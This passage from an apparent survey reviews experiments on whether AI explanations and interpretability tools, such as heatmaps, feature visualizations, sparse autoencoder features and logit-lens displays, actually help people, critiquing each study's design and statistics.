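Overreliance may depend on how much work it takes to check the AI. A worker who wants to verify a highlighted review still has to read the review, which is the whole task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argued that people would check more if an explanation made checking much less work than doing the task.

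In one experiment, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced the path could catch the error.

In the first of five experiments, with 340 people, seeing the path made no detectable difference to overreliance on small (10 × 10 squares) or medium (25 × 25) mazes. On large mazes (50 × 50), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate. The team's preregistered prediction that overreliance would also fall on medium mazes failed. The result on large mazes rests on about 255 decisions per group, because each participant given large mazes saw only three wrong answers.

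Later experiments were consistent with the same account. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

The experiments refute the idea that explanations can never reduce overreliance. It is much less certain how far the results apply to existing methods, because Vasconcelos and colleagues built a visible error, such as a path crossing a wall, into every wrong explanation. Heatmaps have no equivalent error to spot. When GradCAM highlights the wing of a misidentified sparrow, the heatmap may look as sensible as one for a correctly identified bird.

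### Doctors and blackjack players

A concept bottleneck model offers another way to check an AI. The network first predicts features that people have named, such as "plaque" or "scale" in a photo of skin, and then predicts a diagnosis from those features alone. A doctor who thinks the model has missed a plaque can correct this with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changes. Earlier automated tests had shown that such models become more accurate when a computer corrects the features they got wrong.

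Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested whether this works when people make the corrections. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin photos, and 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The corrections often made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the models' final answers. The main exception was a blackjack model that the team had deliberately made less accurate.

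Seeing the concepts seems to have helped the blackjack players a little. With the accurate model, players who saw concepts such as the total of their hand chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the suggestion. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test, which tests only for a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Letting players change the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy.

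The doctors were right 78.3% of the time, while the model was right on seven of the ten photos. But every doctor had the model and its concepts, so the study can't show that either one helped.

Doctors initially agreed with the model on 65.6% of the photos where they moved a slider and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped doctors adjust their trust to match the model's accuracy. A simpler explanation is that doctors are more likely to use the sliders when they doubt a diagnosis. The team could have distinguished between these explanations by making the sliders available on a random half of the photos.

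Choosing between two diagnoses for ten photos is also quite different from a day's work in a clinic. A test on professionals' real work would need to preserve more of the job. For example, a bank could test explanations for fraud review by giving its own reviewers real payments, with their usual records and time limits. Every payment would come with the model's risk score, and a random half would also come with explanations. The bank would score the decisions once it knew which payments were fraudulent. The score should count money and time, because missing a €5,000 fraud costs far more than delaying an honest payment. If the payments with explanations cost the bank as much as those without, the claim that explanations help has failed. Because few such professionals are available, it is especially important to choose a task on which an explanation could help.

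### The most an explanation could add

When an explanation does not improve people's performance, it may have been useless, people may have failed to use it, or the task may have left no room for improvement. Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and always takes the best action.

Let s be the truth about a case, a the action, and u(a, s) the score for taking that action when s is true. An ideal decision-maker who can't see the individual cases takes the action that is best on average, and scores

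R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

where E means the average over cases. One who sees the details x of each case can choose a different action each time, and scores

R_X = Eₓ[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x]]

The difference, R_X − R₀, is the most that anyone could gain from the details of the cases.

Neither formula includes the explanation. A method computes its explanation from the details of the case and the model's output, so an ideal decision-maker who already has both learns nothing more from it. The explanation can help only people who don't make full use of that information, and it can't raise their performance above R_X. This limit is therefore the same for every explanation of this kind on a given task.

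Suppose that 40% of the payments in a fraud reviewer's queue are fraudulent and that each correct decision scores 1. Approving every payment is correct 60% of the time, so R₀ = 0.60. Half of the payments come from a device the customer has used before, and 10% of these are fraudulent. The other half come from a new device, and 70% of these are fraudulent. If nothing else in the records helps predict fraud, the best policy is to approve payments from known devices and block those from new ones, which gives R_X = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80.

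Reviewers without explanations are right 70% of the time. Suppose that an ideal decision-maker who saw only their decisions could do no better than follow them. That leaves 10 points for an explanation to add. The bank then tries an explanation, and the reviewers' accuracy doesn't change. To find out why, Guo and colleagues would give the ideal decision-maker the reviewers' original decisions together with the explanation:

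| Reviewers without explanation | Ceiling | Ideal decision-maker with reviewers' decisions and explanation | Reviewers with explanation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% | People failed to use the explanation |
| 70% | 80% | 70% | 70% | The explanation was useless here |
| 79% | 80% | 80% | 79% | The task left almost nothing to gain |

An explanation that names the device would produce the first row. Because it contains the information, the bank should train its reviewers or redesign the display. An explanation that gives "unusual amount" for every payment would produce the second row, and the bank would need a different explanation. In the third row, the bank needs a different task, because even a perfect explanation could add only one point.

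The ideal decision-maker's score alone can't show that an explanation won't help people. "Check the records again" contains no information about a payment, but it might prompt a reviewer to notice the new device. The diagnosis in the second row also depends on the reviewers' own result. Still, a researcher can estimate the ceiling without any participants, and the remaining room for improvement with a small group who get no explanation. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends making both checks before running the experiment.

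Guo and colleagues applied the method to Lai and Tan's data on fake hotel reviews. The ceiling was roughly 50 points above the best guess made without reading the reviews. People without explanations gained only about 10 of those points, leaving roughly 40 available. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), about a quarter of the available improvement, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11).

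The heatmaps and examples by themselves contained 26% to 39% of the available gain. The rest was in the wording of the reviews, where an explanation could help only by getting people to read better. So these explanations were somewhat useful, but people remained far below the best possible performance.

Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points (interval 3 to 10). The real heatmaps raised it by only 3 points more, and the two intervals overlap. Random highlights may have helped because they made people accept more of the AI's answers, as Lai and Tan found. Comparing a gain with the ceiling shows how large the gain is, but finding its cause still requires a placebo group.

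The method gives a different result for the beer and book reviews, where most explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions had not already captured. The explanations' effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this failure. It probably would have, but they made the calculation after the results were known. A prediction registered before a new experiment would be stronger evidence.

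The ceiling is an estimate. Every review is different, so a decision-maker who memorized each one with its label would look perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews and checking the result on reviews they had set aside, but a different grouping could give a different ceiling.

### Finding a model's fault

Explanations may also help an auditor find faults in a model. This claim fails if auditors with explanations find no more faults than auditors who see only the model's inputs and outputs. The test must include sound models too, or an auditor who calls every model faulty will get a perfect score.

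Guo and colleagues ran a small audit along these lines. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, and picked one of the two at random for each test text. The auditor saw the text, the model's continuation, and descriptions of up to five sparse autoencoder features, and judged whether the model was the one trained on toxic comments. Accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but it rose by 2 points with three, 3 points with four, and 4 points with five.

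An ideal auditor would have got nearly all the available information from the first three features, so this auditor left much of it unused. The result illustrates the method, but it is not evidence about human auditors because the auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B.

### Learning from the model

A claim that people learn from explanations must be tested after the explanations are removed. The claim fails if people who studied the explanations perform no better than people who spent the same time on ordinary practice.

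The most striking test of this kind is in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues. AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human. The team looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, treating each concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. They compared the moves AlphaZero planned to play with a worse continuation it had rejected, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

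v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity along the better and worse lines. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than those of human players.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

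| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, 8 rises, 3 ties and 2 falls with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. At 0.3, the gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

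Practice is a more serious alternative explanation. A dozen puzzles could make a world champion better at this particular test without making them noticeably better at chess. The team had picked positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and the solutions often went against normal chess principles. In one, White gives up the queen for a long-term advantage. After seeing a dozen such solutions, a grandmaster might learn to distrust the natural move without learning any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive ideas, though they argue that players at this level do so anyway.

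They did rule out this kind of explanation for their AI student. Copies of the earlier AlphaZero that trained on examples of a concept improved much more than copies that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They report no such comparison for the grandmasters, so practice alone could explain the grandmasters' improvement.

A fairer test could use the same number of grandmasters. Each would attempt puzzles on four concepts, study AlphaZero's solutions for two of them chosen at random, and then attempt new puzzles on all four. If scores rose as much on the two concepts they hadn't studied as on the two they had, the grandmasters would have learned how to take the test, and the claim that they had learned AlphaZero's concepts would fail.

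## Testing claims about the inside of a network

Schut and colleagues studied concepts inside AlphaZero's network, but they tested the grandmasters' chess. Many researchers make a simpler claim, that a person can understand what one unit or feature in a network responds to. If that claim is true, someone who has studied a few examples should be able to predict which new inputs will activate the unit or feature. This prediction task is forward simulation of one part of a network instead of its final output.

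### One trial of the choice experiment

Suppose a unit in an image classifier responds to feathers. A participant sees nine pictures on the right of the screen that activate the unit strongly, such as parrots, a hawk and a feather boa, and nine on the left that activate it least, such as kitchens and trucks. She has to choose which of two new photos in the middle, an owl and a bus, goes with the pictures on the right. She clicks 1, 2 or 3 beside her chosen photo to show how confident she is, and then learns whether she was right. She doesn't need to know what a unit is to do the task. The unit's score is the share of correct choices, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

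The example pictures are the explanation under test. They can be real photos, chosen from a large collection because they activate the unit most, or synthetic images, which researchers call feature visualizations. To make one, a computer starts with random noise and repeatedly applies

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where x is the image, a is the unit's activity and η is a small step size. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activity.

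Supporters of synthetic images expected them to be more precise than photos. Nearly every photo with feathers also contains a beak, claws or some greenery, so a viewer can't tell which of these the unit responds to. A synthetic image should contain only what drives the unit. But without constraints the procedure produces noisy pictures, so designers add constraints that make the images look more natural but may also make them less accurate.

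### Photos against synthetic images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this experiment on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photos, and close to 50% without any examples. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photos. People who knew about neural networks did no better than lay people. Units that the method's inventors had picked as especially clear were only slightly easier than random ones.

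The photos were meant to be a simple baseline, and their success surprised Borowski and colleagues. The photos may have had an unfair advantage because the two test images were also photos. The team replies that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That is a good answer if the claim is about prediction, but a participant can match an owl to a hawk without knowing that the unit responds to feathers, so the claim that synthetic images reveal what causes a unit to respond needed another test.

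*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a unit in a network to activate. The researchers took a photo that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, if a unit responds to feathers, then in a photo of an owl on a branch, covering the owl's wing should lower the unit's activity more than covering the branch. The participants were 323 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, including 50 in each of five groups that saw different examples or none.

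People without examples were right 60% of the time, and people with any kind of example were right 66–68% of the time. Synthetic images were no better than photos, within the uncertainty of 3–5 points on each figure. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1–6 points higher than the workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

Synthetic images therefore added about 7 points to the score people could get by common sense, though the total was 17 points above guessing. A participant who always chose the copy in which the main object was still visible would have scored 63%.

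### Nine models and 767 units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) was a larger study of whether progress in computer vision had made units easier to understand. It returned to the original choice between two photos and tested 767 units in nine models, with thirty people judging each unit. More than 1,900 workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. The study tested only a sample of units because testing all of the roughly 7,000 in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000.

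People scored around 80% on all nine models when the examples were photos. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and people scored slightly lower on two of the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and ViT. They also scored higher with photos than with synthetic images on all seven models for which the team made both. The team chose the number of units to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points between two models, so the study is good evidence against a large improvement but could have missed a small one.

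The 80% score came from extreme test photos, drawn from roughly the 200 strongest and 200 weakest activations among more than a million images. The team therefore repeated the experiment on two models with test photos from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activity. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photo still activates the unit more than 99% of photos do. When the examples were synthetic images, harder test photos brought accuracy close to chance. Units that were clear in the easy version were not reliably clear in the harder ones.

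### Getting the answer by elimination

Another weakness of the choice experiment is that participants can answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if the weakly activating pictures on the left all show corn, a participant can reject the test photo with corn in it. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the weakly activating pictures were important to their decisions.

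In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about the unit. If people had been relying on the strongly activating pictures, their scores should have fallen to 50%. They were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32, two of the nine models from 2023.

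The new baselines affect comparisons between models. In 2023, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 points above the one for ViT-B/32, which reverses the order. Neither order is secure, because sampling error alone could produce a difference of 3 points. However, the baselines do show that 50% was the wrong starting point for both models.

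To stop participants from answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice task with two others. Participants studied a synthetic image and nine photos, with heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photo. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photo. Others described the feature in a few words. The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The study covered six models and used sparse autoencoder features instead of single units.

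They scored each click from the share p of the photo's pixels with lower activity than the clicked one. If p_μ is the share of pixels below the photo's average activity, the score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ when p is below p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise.

If 80% of the pixels are below average in activity and someone clicks on a pixel that is more active than 90% of the photo, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. A pixel of average activity scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, but random clicks over this photo would average 0.35. Random clicks score lower when a feature's activity is more concentrated, so the scale puts models with concentrated features at somewhat of a disadvantage.

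In the table, the click scores are multiplied by 100, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
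| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many uses. All four did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, even though models with more concentrated features tended to score higher and the scale doesn't favor them. However, the comparison includes only one supervised model of that size. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its ability, but six models are too few to establish this. Even a correlation of −0.77 was not significant.

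As the confidence column shows, asking people whether they understand a feature can be misleading. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on both clicks and agreement.

### Rating the features of language models

Researchers studying language models have often served as their own raters. A rater reads passages in which a sparse autoencoder feature is active, with the relevant words highlighted, and decides whether the feature has a clear meaning. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors judged 30 random features from each autoencoder, mainly using the 20 passages that activated each feature most. They expected some errors, because raters may be overconfident about a feature with several meanings or miss an abstract meaning.

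Raters who know which autoencoder they invented may find its features clearer. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a comparison of a new design with a standard one, in which raters saw features in random order and didn't know which design each came from. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another. The raters did know which part of the network one group of features came from, but that wouldn't favor either design.

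*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) also used blinded ratings. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, for a total of 405 judgments. The three autoencoder designs in the study received similar interpretability ratings.

Blinding makes such a comparison fairer, but a rating of "interpretable" still means only that the rater found a pattern in some passages, without having to predict anything with it. In the comparison of gated and standard autoencoders, the totals imply that only one person judged each feature, so nobody knows whether a second would have seen the same pattern. A rating also doesn't show that the feature affects the model's output or that knowing its meaning is useful. The one-word features that Heap and colleagues found in randomized models might well have received good ratings.

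Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a test that a rater can fail. The rater sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. That passage has random words highlighted, so that a lack of highlights doesn't give it away. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 features from a small language model, human accuracy averaged 65%. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

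This is better evidence than a rating because the task has a correct answer. But the participants were again the authors, who knew what such features tend to look like. A reader might also spot the odd passage because its highlights fall on arbitrary words, without grasping what the other four have in common.

### Why the strongest activations flatter a description

Suppose a rater reads the 20 passages that activate a feature most, finds that they are all about volcanoes, and describes the feature as "volcanoes". In a large collection of text, the feature is active in 10,000 passages. Only 1,500 of them mention volcanoes, and the rest are about other things that build up and burst, such as tempers, boilers and housing bubbles. The description fits every passage the rater read, but only 15% of the passages in which the feature is active.

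The rater has in effect estimated

P(description fits | feature is very active)

whereas someone who wants to use the description needs two other probabilities to be high:

P(description fits | feature is active) and P(feature is active | description fits).

Even if most passages that activate a feature are about volcanoes, the feature may stay inactive on most passages about volcanoes. A rater who sees only activating passages can't detect this, however many they read. The rater also needs passages about volcanoes chosen without regard to whether they activate the feature.

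The results with weaker activations show that the problem is real. Paulo and Belrose took the four activating passages in each trial from the same tenth of the feature's range. Accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and 65% overall, and it was clearly above chance even for the weakest. Zimmermann and colleagues found a steeper decline for images in 2023, perhaps because their examples were always extreme, whereas Paulo and Belrose's were as weak as the passages people had to match them with. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed raters passages from the whole range, an improvement that any rating study could easily copy.

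### Novices looking inside a language model

Even if people can understand single features, looking inside a model may not teach them how it works. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested a tool meant to teach them this. PatchLens shows a language model's internal state as a grid of words. Each row is a piece of the prompt, each column is a layer, and each cell contains the word the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Researchers call this technique the logit lens.

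Users can also drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's, which copies the internal state in that cell. For example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If a user drags in a cell from the middle layers of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the answer changes to "Paris", so the copied state must have carried information that the answer depended on.

The team randomly assigned people with no formal background in AI to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that explains the parts of a language model with interactive diagrams. After exclusions, 32 people remained in the PatchLens group and 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. Participants then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

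PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The experiment doesn't show whether Transformer Explainer is better or the two are about equal, but it is evidence against any claim that PatchLens teaches this material much better. A quarter of the difference came from one question whose answers used the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and PatchLens doesn't. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in AI at the start.

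Every group used a tool and nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores don't show whether people learned anything from either tool. The questions covered only what people could learn from both tools, so they didn't test the main thing PatchLens adds. A more direct test of that would be to show people two new prompts and ask them which cell they would have to copy to change the answer.

PatchLens led more people to write their own prompts. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. That may be a good sign, but it doesn't show that they learned more.

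### Internal activity as text

The logit lens is a simple way of translating a network's activity into text, and its output is easy to read too much into. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop on the technique for 13 philosophy students. One student gave a model the pattern "king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model produced "co", presumably for "copilot". A word can rank highly in a middle layer without affecting the answer, so the student was right to be unsure what to conclude, even though the model appeared to consider a gender stereotype and then drop it.

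The PatchLens experiment did not test whether people interpret such words correctly. Lincroft and colleagues write that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from other kinds of methods, mainly ones that score the importance of inputs. Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a course page on checking interpretability findings, describes human studies as the gold standard. In its checklist for student projects, *Week 10* calls for a human study only "if feasible", but adds that even three to five participants are worth having and that students should measure performance as well as trust.

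An activity-to-text tool may produce a fluent translation that contains nothing a reader couldn't guess from the prompt, so a test of the tool would need unusually careful comparison groups. One group could see only the prompt, a second the prompt and the real translation, and a third the prompt and a translation of the activity from a different run on a similar prompt. All three groups would predict what the model does next, using prompts for which its behaviour is hard to guess. If the group with real translations predicted no better than the other two, the claim that the tool helps people foresee the model's behaviour would fail.

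## Self-reports and implicit signals of usefulness

A performance test needs a task with right answers and people willing to do it. Such tests are expensive, and a company with a million users can't test every user. Researchers therefore often settle for evidence that costs almost nothing to collect. They ask people what they think of an explanation, or look at records of what people did with it.

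Self-reports are people's own ratings of their satisfaction, trust, confidence or understanding, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Implicit signals are behaviour that software records without asking participants for a rating, such as how fast they answer, what they click, how long they look at an explanation, and whether they accept the AI's advice. Neither can be scored as correct or incorrect. A researcher has to infer usefulness from a response time of four seconds, for example, and a useless explanation can often produce the same time.

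| Signal | Usual reading | What else would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| High satisfaction | The explanation helped | The task went well, or the assistant was pleasant |
| High trust | People have learned that the AI is reliable | The AI seems competent because its explanations are hard work |
| High confidence | People understand the model | The explanation is fluent |
| Fast answers | The explanation made the answer obvious | Carelessness, or copying the AI |
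| Long time on the explanation | Careful study | Confusion, a longer text, or a phone call |
| Many clicks | Interest | A search for something the explanation doesn't contain |
| Accepting the advice | The explanation gave good reasons | The person already agreed, or accepts whatever the AI recommends |

Explanations can make people more confident for reasons other than improved accuracy. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised volunteers' confidence far more than their accuracy.

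### Time, clicks and acceptance

Studies differ on whether fast responses indicate understanding. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) treats fast and accurate answers as a sign of intuitive understanding. But in *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), participants who took longer to predict a classifier's outputs tended to predict them better.

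In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025), 283 participants each forecast whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion with or without an explanation, and then made a final choice. The researchers hadn't planned to study time, but they found that participants spent less than five seconds on the final choice in 44.8% of cases. They had also hidden an instruction in one explanation to pick the wrong option, and 87% of those shown that explanation missed the instruction.

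These participants' answers don't suggest that they were careless. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people answered easy cases quickly rather than because haste helped. The hidden instruction came with the easiest student, for whom the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on.

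The time people take also depends on the explanation's format. Three of the four groups saw the same information about which facts had mattered to the AI, each in a different format. Compared with the group that saw no explanation, people took about 1.9 times as long with highlights in the data table, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart, and 4.0 times as long with text. Using time to measure engagement would favor the text, which may simply take longer to read.

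How much people use a tool has not been a better signal of its usefulness either. Schuff and colleagues gave some participants a box in which they could type any sentence and see how the classifier labelled it. About a fifth never used it, and using it made no detectable difference to how well people predicted the classifier. In the PatchLens experiment, the group that wrote far more of its own prompts also did not score higher on the quiz.

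Acceptance of advice is closer to what a buyer cares about, since it is part of the decision. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a 2025 research seminar, distinguishes this kind of reliance from trust. Reliance is behavior that researchers can observe, but it doesn't prove trust, which is a relationship between a person and a system. For example, a nurse may follow a program she distrusts because her hospital requires it.

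Counting every accepted recommendation would include cases where the person already agreed. One remedy is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, the equivalent is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a valuer first prices a house at €300,000, sees the AI's figure of €400,000 and settles on €350,000, the weight is 0.5. Both measures are reliable only if the first answer was serious, and people who know that advice is coming may not put effort into it. Neither measure distinguishes good advice from bad, so overreliance raises both. In the student experiment, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestions. But the AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73%, so people could have done as well by copying it.

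### Accuracy and speed in one number

Schmidt and Biessmann tried to make response time more informative by combining it with accuracy. Their information transfer rate measures how much a person's answers reveal about the model's predictions, per second of work:

ITR = I(H; M) / t

Here H is the person's answer, M is the model's prediction and t is the average response time in seconds. I(H; M) is the mutual information between the two, measured in bits:

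I(H; M) = Σ p(h, m) × log₂ [ p(h, m) / (p(h) p(m)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of answer and prediction. Suppose that a worker sorts film reviews into positive and negative, that she and the model each call half of them positive, and that they agree on 80%. Each kind of agreement then has a probability of 0.4 and each kind of disagreement 0.1, so

I = 0.8 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.28 bits

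If she takes 8 seconds per review, her rate is 0.035 bits per second. With highlighted words, she agrees with the model on 90% of reviews and takes 6 seconds per review, so her rate is 0.53 / 6 ≈ 0.089 bits per second, about two and a half times as high.

Someone who clicks at random scores zero at any speed, so the formula penalizes pure carelessness, but it can still reward rushing. A worker who agrees with the model on 80% of reviews and spends 3 seconds on each scores 0.093, slightly more than the careful worker with highlights.

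In the experiments, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled film reviews as positive or negative and sorted book descriptions into nine categories. They never saw the model's predictions. Some texts had three highlighted words, chosen either by LIME or by COVAR, a much simpler method based on how strongly each word goes with a given prediction. The rates, in bits per second, were:

| Task | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
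|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Book descriptions | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.189 |

On film reviews, the workers' average time fell from 8.91 seconds without highlights to 6.66 with COVAR, and the share they labelled correctly rose from 78% to 85%. In a separate placebo test on books, highlighting random words lowered accuracy by 4.5%, so the gains probably didn't come merely from having words highlighted.

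The rate is weaker evidence of understanding than its name suggests. The workers' job was to give the correct label, and the model was right on about 87% of texts, so anything that made workers more accurate would also have made them agree with the model more. A highlighted word like "hilarious" also gives away the model's answer, the leak Hase and Bansal warned about. A high rate shows that the highlights conveyed the answer quickly, but not that anybody learned why the model gave it.

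Schmidt and Biessmann also compute the rate with the true labels in place of the model's predictions, and divide the first rate by the second to get a "trust coefficient". For film reviews with COVAR it was 1.2, meaning that workers' answers carried more information about the model's predictions than about the true labels. They read this as a sign of too much trust. In their formula, both rates are divided by the same average decision time, which cancels out, so the coefficient can't reflect how long people take to decide, although they say it does.

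The method is attractive because it doesn't require a separate test. A company that pays people to check a model's labels already has their answers and the model's predictions, and can easily record the times. It could show explanations on a random half of the items and compare the rates without interrupting anyone's work. The times would be noisier than in the experiment, where timing started only when a worker pressed a button to reveal the text.

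### What people prefer and what helps them

Developers can use ratings to help choose between two designs. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's ratings lead to the right choice, and whether this depends on the task.

Participants saw photos of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained itself either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, which was to predict the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people made the judgment themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with each kind of explanation in turn, and the rest had either the recommendation alone or no AI.

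| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The ratings reversed between the tasks. When people predicted the AI's decisions, 62% preferred the version with similar plates, but when they made the decisions themselves, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. A team that relied on ratings from the real task would have picked the ingredient lists, even though people who saw them caught fewer of the AI's mistakes and were wrong about half the time when the AI was wrong.

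Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a difference in effort caused the reversal. People have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but when judging a plate of food they can skip the explanations and accept the AI's recommendation. In a third study, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as participants had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have forced them to examine the explanations, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

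Despite these results, ratings have some value. In one comparison they matched performance, as people trusted the AI more with explanations than without (3.56 against 3.17) and also made better decisions with them (74% correct against 68%). The two kinds of explanation also led to about the same accuracy overall, because only a quarter of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The tasks differed in other ways too, since people predicting the AI's output were told the true fat content, and the explanations in the decision task included the recommendation. Still, the team repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

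### Surveys and placebos

A harder test of a survey is whether its ratings differ between real and empty explanations. In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people who had practised with informative explanations made clearly smaller errors than those who had practised with placebos. Afterwards, both groups rated their agreement with a series of statements on a 7-point scale.

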